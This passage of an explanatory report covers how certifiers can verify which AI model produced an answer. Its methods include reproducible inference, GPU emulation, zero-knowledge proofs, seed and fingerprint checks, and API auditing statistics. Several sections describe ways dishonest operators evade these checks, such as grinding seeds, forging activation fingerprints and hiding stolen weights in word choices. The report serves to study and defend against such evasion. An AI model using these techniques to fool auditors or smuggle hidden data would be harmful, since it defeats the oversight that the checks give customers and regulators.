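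Much of LLM-42's saving comes from making only selected requests repeatable. That suits a developer looking for a bug, but a certifier needs to be able to choose any request afterwards. If the shop turned the feature on only for some customers, it would know which answers nobody could check exactly, so it would have to use LLM-42 for every request. With every request repeatable, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

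### Reproducing answers from ordinary engines

An operator may not need special kernels. If rounding depends on a few known conditions, a certifier can recreate them and get the same result. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested this with unmodified versions of vLLM and Transformers, another widely used program for running models. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

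The tests ran several model families on rented NVIDIA GPUs, with prompts typically 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the models' internal values and token probabilities, which reveal smaller differences than the text does. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same GPU type, software versions, quantization, batch size and division of the model among GPUs.

GPUs of the same type produced matching results, even when they came from different cloud companies. Results from NVIDIA's H100 and H200 also matched, because the two have the same arithmetic circuits, but neither matched the older A100. Replacing version 11.8 of NVIDIA's CUDA software with 12.1 changed the internal values by 1–5%. The number of requests affected the result, but the contents of other customers' requests never did.

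The exception was kernels that use atomic additions, including some that handle weights quantized to whole numbers. With the same weights, Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results on one vLLM kernel and varying results on another. The results from Kimi K2 Thinking also varied, and Cankaya traced the cause to the conversion of its 4-bit weights. A laboratory could avoid this by certifying a build that uses a different kernel, if a suitable one exists.

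To make an answer reproducible, the operator has to record:

- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the quantized form that the server uses;
- how the operator divided the model among GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer;
- the versions of the engine and its numerical libraries, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every step.

The certified build's manifest can cover everything except the batch size, which the operator logs as one number per step. If the engine reads some customers' prompts while it writes other customers' answers in the same batch, the log must also include each request's stage and length. With batch-invariant kernels, the operator can leave out the batch size. The certifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed to reproduce the choice of words.

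The operator can hash the values that the last layer produces for the last token, instead of saving all the model's internal values, which would take up far too much space. The hashed values depend on nearly all the earlier computation, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the whole computation was the same. But even a small, honest mistake, such as forgetting to record a library update, makes the check fail just as fraud would, so certifiers would need a procedure for investigating failures.

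### Finding hidden work

Cankaya focuses mainly on operators who will cheat if they think they won't be caught, such as a government under a treaty that limits AI development. Such an operator might run a secret project on monitored computers by adding an unreported request to every batch.

Approximate checks can miss a wrong batch size. When Cankaya repeated computations on a different type of GPU, changing the quantization format produced differences 21–27 times as large as those caused by the hardware alone. A wrong batch size produced differences only 1.03–1.08 times as large, so the certifier could not have distinguished it from the hardware difference. An exact comparison can reveal the wrong batch size because there is no hardware difference to hide it.

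Even an exact comparison can miss an extra request in the batch. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. A match therefore shows only that the answer came from the recorded computation or an equivalent one. With batch-invariant kernels, an extra request would not change the results at all, so a treaty inspector might prefer an operator not to use them.

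### Imitating a GPU in software

A certifier may not have the same GPUs as the operator. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of a GPU. Some of those steps don't follow the usual mathematical standard. For example, NVIDIA's chips use quick approximations for exponentials, so Cankaya recorded a chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator also needs a catalogue of the kernels that NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS, uses for matrices of different sizes.

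Most tests covered separate parts of Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. The emulator matched the output of a layer's feed-forward block on four types of GPU. On an A100, it also matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in the attention block, which relates tokens to one another, for a 4,000-token text. These results used CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library, though cuBLAS gave the same values in many tests. The emulator also reproduced the complete model on texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

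On an H100, the emulator failed for a text of 100 tokens. In one step of the feed-forward block, 37.9% of the values differed because cuBLAS had used a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't model. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no new kind of arithmetic, so extending the emulator to them seems feasible. Chips from other makers would need their own measurements.

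### How many answers to check

Recomputing every answer would cost at least as much as running the service. A certifier can check a random sample instead. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong and the certifier checks $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If 1% of answers are wrong and the certifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The total number of answers hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. For 95% confidence, the certifier needs roughly $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are wrong, so about 30 are enough if a tenth are wrong.

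Cankaya estimates how much computation it would take to check 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors full-time, or at least 30 with the emulator's extra work. If one output in a thousand were wrong, checking this sample would have a 96% chance of catching at least one error. The check would take about one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed for all the traffic on OpenRouter, which handles about two trillion tokens a day.

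That estimate treats the 3,200 requests as independent, although they come from 50 batches of 64. A dishonest operator might run whole batches on the wrong model. If it did this to one batch in a thousand, checking 50 batches would have only a 5% chance of catching it. The certifier should therefore draw requests from many different batches.

The most important assumption is that the operator can't predict which answers the certifier will check. Suppose the shop handled 100,000 conversations in June. On 1 July it puts all the records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, so it can't change them later without being noticed. The certifier draws 300 random numbers only after that, and asks for the matching conversations. If the shop can't produce one of them, the certifier should count it as a failure, since otherwise the shop could claim to have lost any incriminating records.

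The formula also assumes that the records are complete and that every check of a wrong answer detects the error. The certifier can test the first assumption by posing as a customer. If checks detect only half of the wrong answers they examine, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of answers, instead of 95%.

Spot checks work best against cheating that has to be frequent to be worthwhile, such as using a cheaper model to save money. If the shop gave a manipulated answer to one of its 100,000 customers, 300 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

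To recompute an output, the certifier also needs the model's weights and the conversation that produced the output. Developers of closed models may not want to share the weights, and customers may object to an outsider reading their conversations.

### Checking a computation without seeing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the operator keep the weights secret. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It can then prove that these weights produced a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone who has the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof. Attestation also keeps the weights secret and takes much less computation, but it requires trusting the chip maker instead of the mathematics behind these proofs.

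*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs are built. The operator rewrites the model's computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate results. For functions such as exponentials, the operator proves that each input appears with its output in a fixed table. Most of the remaining work is long sums, which a verifier can check without adding up all the terms, using a method called sumcheck.

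A small example shows how sumcheck works. Suppose the operator has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. It uses a formula that produces these numbers when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1:

$$f(x,y) = 3 - x + 2y + 3xy.$$

The formula also has values for other choices of $x$ and $y$, and the checker uses these to test the claim:

1. The operator adds up the two values of $y$ and sends the result, $g(x) = 8 + x$. The checker confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17$.
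2. The checker picks a random value for $x$, say 4, and calculates $g(4) = 12$. The operator sends $h(y) = f(4,y) = -1 + 14y$. The checker confirms that $h(0) + h(1) = -1 + 13 = 12$.
3. The checker picks a random value for $y$, say 3, and calculates $h(3) = 41$. The operator uses its commitment to prove that $f(4,3)$ really is 41.

If the operator had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false formula in step 1, such as $g(x) = 8 + 2x$, which agrees with the true formula only at $x = 0$. In practice the checker chooses from an enormous range of numbers, so it would almost certainly pick a value at which the formulas differ. The operator would then have to send another false formula in step 2, and the final check would almost certainly fail.

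Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The messages reveal a little about the secret numbers, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask the messages.

Checking a proof is quick, but producing one takes far longer than running the model. AI chips are fast because they use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic with larger ones. The operator also has to account for every intermediate result. One proof for a text of 16,384 tokens involved about 600 billion committed numbers.

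### What the proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. Proving every new token separately would be too slow to be practical. *TopLoc* (January 2025) estimated that a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. Newer systems can prove a whole reply at once.

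On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and can then be used for about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

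Later in November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system from the company MoonMath.ai that can prove longer texts. With a 32-billion-weight model on one GPU, the system took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove 16,384. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 13 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion |
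| Tokens proved per second | 2.6 | 110 | 44 |
| GPU time compared with running the model | Not given | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of one proof | Under 0.2 MB | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds (smaller model) | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The speeds come from different GPUs and models, so they allow only a rough comparison. The proofs also cover different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and a reply that has been cut short will still pass. Sable checks every token, the random choices and where the reply ends. It is meant for models whose weights are already public. It does not mask its messages, and Solberg calculates that about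 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

FlashProve also can't handle texts longer than 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models, and doesn't hide the model's architecture. The time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to prove that the protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret. Those guarantees don't automatically extend to the fast program most people would use to check FlashProve's proofs, although it agreed with a slower Lean version in every test.

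### The proof covers a different version of the model

These proofs need exact arithmetic, so both FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This version's output often differs from the original model's. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when Anthropic's team compared 192 replies from an ordinary engine with the whole-number version, none of the replies matched that version's top choice at every token.

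According to Solberg, FlashProve's top choice differs from the 16-bit model's at about 7–9% of positions. If each token had an independent 7% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand times. An honest operator with an ordinary engine could therefore almost never prove its replies under the strict standard.

The operator can solve this by serving the whole-number version to customers. Solberg wrote an engine for Sable that serves this version. With one request at a time, it was slightly faster than an ordinary 8-bit engine, and with 32 requests it generated tokens at 79% of the ordinary rate. Its top choice of token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit versions in tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The losses are modest, but the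 whole-number version, like a quantized file, needs its own laboratory test.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the ordinary engine unchanged. The operator would commit to the engine's intermediate results, and the proof would cover a random sample of the steps, with an allowance for rounding in each. Every sampled step starts from the engine's recorded values, so rounding differences can't build up from one step to the next.

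In Song's public mode, software chooses the sample instead of a certifier, deriving it from a hash of the operator's records. A dishonest operator could therefore keep changing a record slightly until the sample was favourable. To guard against this, Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and requires 315 samples, 105 from each of three groups. If half the steps in a group were wrong, each attempt would have a $(1/2)^{105}$ chance of missing them all, so the chance of any attempt succeeding would still be negligible after $2^{64}$ tries.

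At this setting, however, an operator can get just under half the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work per proof. Song's prototype is also at an early stage. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove one response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and part of the argument that the faster version preserves secrecy is unfinished.

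A certifier could instead use full proofs for spot checks. At Solberg's price, proving all 100,000 of the chatbot's June conversations would cost $6,400 if each were 4,096 tokens long. If the shop committed to its records and then proved only 300 conversations that the certifier drew at random, the proofs would cost about $19. The shop would still have to serve the whole-number version to every customer, because it wouldn't know in advance which conversations it would have to prove.

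## How can the random choice of words be verified?

When a certifier recomputes an answer from the parcel chatbot, it gets the probability of every word the model could have chosen. Suppose the answer began with "I", which had a probability of 0.3. The certifier can confirm that "I" was a possible first word, but can't tell whether a fair draw produced it or the shop picked it. An operator that controls the draw can control the text. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that dictated the exact words of the small model GPT-2 in 538 of 540 trials by tampering only with its random numbers.

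If the provider records the random seed for each conversation, a certifier can check every draw, rather than look for bias over millions of draws as a laboratory does with a slot machine. But rounding may make the certifier's scores differ slightly from the provider's, so the certifier has to tell harmless differences from dishonest choices.

### Adding noise to the scores

vLLM and many other engines choose tokens by Gumbel-max sampling. After applying top-k and top-p, the engine draws a random number for each remaining token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total:

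$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The second formula gives the noise $g_i$ a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability.

For example, at temperature 1:

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
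| Second | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The engine picks the second token, although the first has a higher score. Over many draws, it would pick the first about 56% of the time, the second 34% and the third 9%.

### Measuring how far a word is from the expected one

Token-DiFR, the method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses this to check an answer. The certifier runs the conversation and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. It then regenerates the noise from the seed, adds it to the scores, and finds the token with the highest total at each position. The margin is that total minus the total of the token the operator reported.

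In the example, the margin is zero if the operator reports the second token, 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 if it reports the first, and 1.9 if it reports the third. A token that top-k or top-p should have excluded gets an infinite margin, which the certifier caps so that one such token can't dominate the average.

A margin of 0.3 on one token is suspicious but proves little. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only one or two tokens in 1,000 had a margin above 0.15. With a 4-bit version of the model, at least one token in 100 had a margin above 1. The certifier therefore averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

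Karvonen and colleagues collected honest runs on NVIDIA A100 and H200 GPUs, with the model on one GPU or split across four. They tested three models on 2,000 prompts each. In most honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched the certifier's prediction exactly. But a run with the wrong seed still matched 76–85% of the time, because one token often has such a high probability that the noise doesn't change which token is chosen. The certifier therefore can't tell from most tokens whether the operator cheated.

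The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens looks worse than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
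| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

So 300 tokens, about one long answer, are nearly enough to detect a 4-bit model. To wrongly accuse at most 1% of honest operators, a certifier needs more, perhaps 1,000 tokens. It can pool several answers to get them, but this works best when the fault affects every answer. If an operator sends one customer in 100 to a cheaper model, the answers from the correct model will mask most of the difference.

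### Why small changes are harder to find

Token-DiFR was poor at detecting the temperature change because the honest runs came from different GPUs, whose rounding differences were large enough to hide the change. When the certifier used the same GPU type, engine and set-up as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A manifest that names the processor and engine therefore makes the check more sensitive, if the certifier can get the same equipment.

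Which runs count as honest is partly a matter of judgment. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on another engine, Hugging Face Transformers, only about 95% of its tokens matched. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main comparison because accepting them would have meant accepting differences as large as those from the 8-bit fault. A certification standard would have to define in advance which runs to accept.

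Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one test, 1% of the time the sampler ignored the scores and picked one of the top two tokens at random. The average margin missed this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a version that counted only the most extreme margins detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

A simpler check would ignore the seed and measure how probable the chosen words were on average. It detects temperature changes well, but an operator can fool it. A 4-bit model tends to choose words that the original model finds less likely, and lowering the temperature offsets this. When Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature so that the average matched the original's, the simpler check did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model, because fooling it would also have required matching each individual draw.

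### A test of five providers

Most outside providers don't share their seeds, but at temperature zero the seed isn't needed because there is no noise to reproduce. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature zero to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens from each, and compared the margins with those of their own full-precision and quantized copies of the model.

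Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so a larger difference doesn't mean that a provider secretly switched to a worse model.

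A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the right model only at temperature zero. To check ordinary conversations, the certifier needs the random seeds used to generate them.

### Hidden messages and seeds out of step

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, apply the same idea to detecting the theft of model weights. An attacker who has taken over a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, for instance by choosing "large" to mean 0 and "big" to mean 1. The text would look normal, but the word choices wouldn't match the seed.

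They estimate how likely the recorded seed was to produce each token, allowing for some rounding. Their method also works for engines that use a single random number per token. Suppose such an engine picks "Your" if the number falls between 0 and 0.6 and "I" if it falls between 0.6 and 0.9, and rounding typically moves a boundary by about 0.01. If the number was 0.605 and the server wrote "Your", rounding could plausibly explain the mismatch, with a likelihood of about 31%. If the number was 0.72, the boundary would have had to move by 0.12, and the likelihood is practically zero.

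For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this check left a thief less than 0.5% of the text's capacity for hiding data. The researchers estimate that it would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

Without a seed, the operator could choose any plausible answer without being caught. A seed leaves it far fewer choices. In these experiments, rounding made the next token uncertain at only about 2% of positions, usually between two candidates. That is about four positions in a 200-token answer, so the operator could still choose between roughly 16 versions undetected.

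The certifier also has to use random numbers the same way as the engine. According to Rinberg and colleagues, some engines, such as Ollama, don't draw a random number when top-p leaves only one candidate. Suppose the generator's next three numbers are 0.31, 0.72 and 0.15, and the second word has only one candidate. The engine uses 0.72 for the third word, while a certifier that draws a number for every word uses 0.15. From then on, an honest server looks as if it used the wrong seed. To avoid this, the engine can compute each word's random number from the seed and the word's position, so that skipping a draw doesn't affect later words.

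The same seed can also give different words on different engines. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) notes that llama.cpp and Hugging Face Transformers use one random number per token, while vLLM uses a different random number generator and draws one number for each candidate token. The manifest should therefore identify the sampling code as well as its settings.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service, complicates verification further. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them. Random numbers are used differently in each case, so the server would have to record whether each token was accepted or replaced. Both teams outline a check for this but haven't tested it.

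### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

If an operator can't share its seeds, it can send a fingerprint of the model's internal values, or activations, with each answer. The certifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints. TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and their positions. Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses all the values by combining them with random weights that both sides know.

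Suppose the values are 3, 1 and −2, and the random weights are 0.6, 0 and −0.8. The fingerprint is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + (−2) × (−0.8) = 3.4. A quantized model might have values of 2.8, 1.3 and −1.9, which give a fingerprint of 3.2. Real models have thousands of values per token, and the fingerprint keeps perhaps eight numbers. This compression mostly preserves differences between the full sets of values.

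Activation-DiFR needs far less text than Token-DiFR because it gets some evidence from every token, even when both models pick the same token. It detected a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens. It sends 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

A valid fingerprint shows only that the text and the model's internal values are consistent, since an operator can make a valid one for text from any source. At a strict false-alarm rate, Activation-DiFR detected a wrong seed or temperature no better than guessing.

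An operator could save money by writing an answer with a cheaper model, then running the certified model over the finished text to forge the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the operator would gain nothing, since it would have to run the right model anyway, but by their own estimate a model processes a finished text three to five times as efficiently as it writes one. If an answer costs $1 to write with the certified model and 20 cents with the cheaper one, fingerprinting would add 20–33 cents, and the operator would save about half. A certifier should therefore check the seed too if it can.

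### Who picks the seed?

If the shop picks the seed, it can generate many answers, send the customer the one it likes best, and record the seed that produced it. Every check will pass, because the certified model did write that answer with that seed.

Suppose a customer whose parcel is lost asks for a refund, and the certified model persuades such customers to take a voucher in 10% of its answers. If the shop tries up to 20 seeds, its chance of finding one that produces a voucher answer is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The search takes even less computation if a single word determines whether the answer pushes the voucher, because the shop can compute the scores for that word once and only has to draw new noise for each seed.

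The customer could choose the seed instead. vLLM accepts a seed with each request, and so did OpenAI's 4o-mini when Rinberg and colleagues tested it. They sent one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and found that every answer continued the same way at about 95% of the points they compared. But they advise against letting users set seeds where theft is a concern, because hidden messages are easier to limit if an outside accomplice doesn't know the seed.

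The shop and the customer can also create the seed together:

1. Before the conversation, the shop picks a long secret number $s$ and publishes its hash, which commits it to that number.
2. The customer's app sends the question with a random number $r$.
3. The engine uses $H(s \,\|\, r)$, the hash of the two numbers joined together, as the seed.
4. Later, the shop reveals $s$ to the certifier, which compares it with the published hash, recomputes the seed and checks the answer.

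The shop can't change $s$ after it sees $r$, and the customer can't steer the answer without knowing $s$. The shop must commit to one secret for each request, or it could publish 1,000 hashes and later pick the secret that gives the answer it prefers. The shop could also pretend that the server had crashed in order to get a new $r$ from the app. A retry should use the original numbers, and the certifier should investigate operators whose servers crash unusually often.

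Audits that check only a sample of a calculation need the same rule. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, found that an operator could try a new set of records every 12.5 milliseconds until it got a sample it liked. They therefore want an outside service to accept exactly one set per request before anyone knows the random challenge.

With a verifiable random function, the shop would not have to reveal its secret. The shop has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each input, the secret key gives exactly one output, along with a proof that anyone can check using the public key. If the input is the request number and the customer's $r$, the shop has only one valid seed. *VOW* (2026) uses a related function to detect watermarks in AI text, and the server proves that it used the key it had committed to.

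*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) proposes using a verifiable random function to supply the random number for each token. No AI service appears to do this yet, or to commit to its seeds in advance. The cryptography takes little compute compared with running a model, so the main obstacle is probably that nobody requires it.

A third option is a public beacon, a service that regularly publishes new random numbers. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes audits in which somebody first publishes a statement, then hashes it together with a later number from NIST's beacon to get the seed. This would be a good way to choose which conversations to audit, but customers wouldn't want to wait for the next number before getting an answer.

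### What a customer can test through an API

A customer who has only an API can't check individual draws but can ask many questions and see whether the answers follow the expected pattern. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), *Model Equality Testing*, the customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. The test counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token, then compares three averages:

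$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{copy, copy}} + \bar{k}_{\text{API, API}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{copy, API}}.$$

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two answers from the API, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the API agree at only 9. Then $D$ = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the API served the same model, the last average would also be about 12 and $D$ would be close to zero. Comparing the trusted copy with itself many times shows how large $D$ can get by chance.

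With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, with false alarms limited to 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a reduction in precision from 32 to 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. Some services were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been.

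The test from *Model Equality Testing* did less well in a later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). It detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, little better than chance, so a pass is weak evidence that a provider hasn't quantized the model. Answers could also differ noticeably between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider.

Repeated prompts also make an audit easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the API per prompt, so it can use ordinary questions. The auditor generates typically 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then scores every answer, including the API's, by how far down the copy's list of likely words its tokens were. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100, its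 rank is 0.37.

Over many prompts, an honest provider's ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a quantized model tends to choose less likely words, too many ranks will be close to 1. Zhu and colleagues found this test more powerful than Gao and colleagues' test in every setting they tried, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it couldn't reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

*AgentProv* (2026) extends this kind of test to tool use. Suppose the certified parcel chatbot searches the database in 80% of its replies to a certain question and asks for an order number in the other 20%. A version that searches in only 70% and asks in 30% is probably a different build, though the customer would need a few hundred replies to be confident of that.

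These tests require a trusted copy, or at least earlier answers from one. A laboratory that can't share a closed model could publish a large set of answers from the certified build, though the operator could then recognise the questions.

### Changes that affect only some answers

A provider may use the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a newer test, is designed to detect providers that replace the model in 10% of their answers. With 200 queries, its chance of detecting the main substitute ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the model family and the prompts.

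Detecting a substitute model takes many more queries when it produces a smaller share of the answers. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the number of queries grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ when the substitute is easy to recognise and $1/\epsilon^2$ when it isn't, where $\epsilon$ is that share. If 200 queries are enough to detect a share of 10%, a share of 1% would need 2,000 in the easy case and 20,000 in the hard one.

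Even a test that finds a difference can't identify its cause. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that an operator can turn one set of word probabilities into any other by adjusting the scores, as long as the new set doesn't include words that the model had ruled out. Suppose the model recommends courier A 60% of the time and courier B 40%. To swap these shares, the operator adds $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, to B's score and subtracts the same amount from A's. The answers would look exactly like those of a different model that preferred B. The operator could also limit the change to questions about couriers, and a test with other questions would miss it.

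Choosing among answers can even leave the overall frequency of each kind unchanged. Suppose the certified build offers a refund in 30% of disputed cases. The shop could generate several answers to each complaint, then send refund offers to customers who might post angry reviews and refusals to everyone else, keeping the refund rate at 30%. The certified model would have written every answer, and a test that measures only how often each kind of answer appears would miss the selection. If the shop couldn't choose the seeds, each complaint would have only one valid answer, and a spot check could reveal that the shop had sent a different one.

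## What can tests show about behaviour that the code does not specify?

If a customer of the parcel chatbot found that the files match the manifest, that attestation confirms what the server loaded, and that recomputed answers agree, the customer would know which build had answered. That build could still behave badly, because it would have any fault that the laboratory missed.

A laboratory can calculate a slot machine's payout from the rules its programmers wrote, but nobody wrote rules that determine how a language model answers each question. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model's answers to many examples were good enough. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers how the model will answer a new question, so the laboratory has to ask it questions and look at the answers.

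### What a clean record allows

Suppose the laboratory draws $n$ questions independently and at random from those that customers ask, and the chatbot handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The laboratory wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

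The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

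So 3,000 clean tests are consistent with 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. To reduce that to one failure, the laboratory would need three times as many clean tests as there will be conversations. The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

If the chatbot fails some tests, the laboratory can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which generalises the same calculation. Three failures in 3,000 tests give an observed failure rate of 0.1% and a 95% upper limit of about 0.26%.

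The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the laboratory recognises every failure. If the laboratory makes its 3,000 questions by rewording 100 originals, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, they count as only about 100 tests and the limit is 3%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson confidence limits to estimate how likely a model is to produce harmful output. When none of the sampled outputs was harmful, the lower limit was zero, so the samples couldn't show whether the model never produces harmful output or rarely does.

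Calculation can replace part of the sampling. For a given prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability that the model's answer breaks a rule. The prompts still have to come from a random sample. One application combined ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts, using 100–200 different contexts for each request. The resulting guarantee covers prompts from that collection, but an attacker may use others.

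### When real use differs from the tests

Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.01% of requests in English and 5% of requests in Polish, and one test question in 1,000 is in Polish. Its overall failure rate in the test is about 0.015%, so it has a 64% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The shop then opens in Poland, and one conversation in five is now in Polish. The failure rate rises to about 1%, ten times the limit in the laboratory's report, although every hash still matches. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs distribution shift.

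The laboratory can partly allow for differences between the requests in its tests and those in use. If no kind of request is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the tests, the limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean tests becomes $3c/n$. Polish requests became 200 times as common, so the limit after 3,000 clean tests would be 20%, which is correct but nearly useless. If the tests contained no Polish at all, they would set no limit on failures in Polish.

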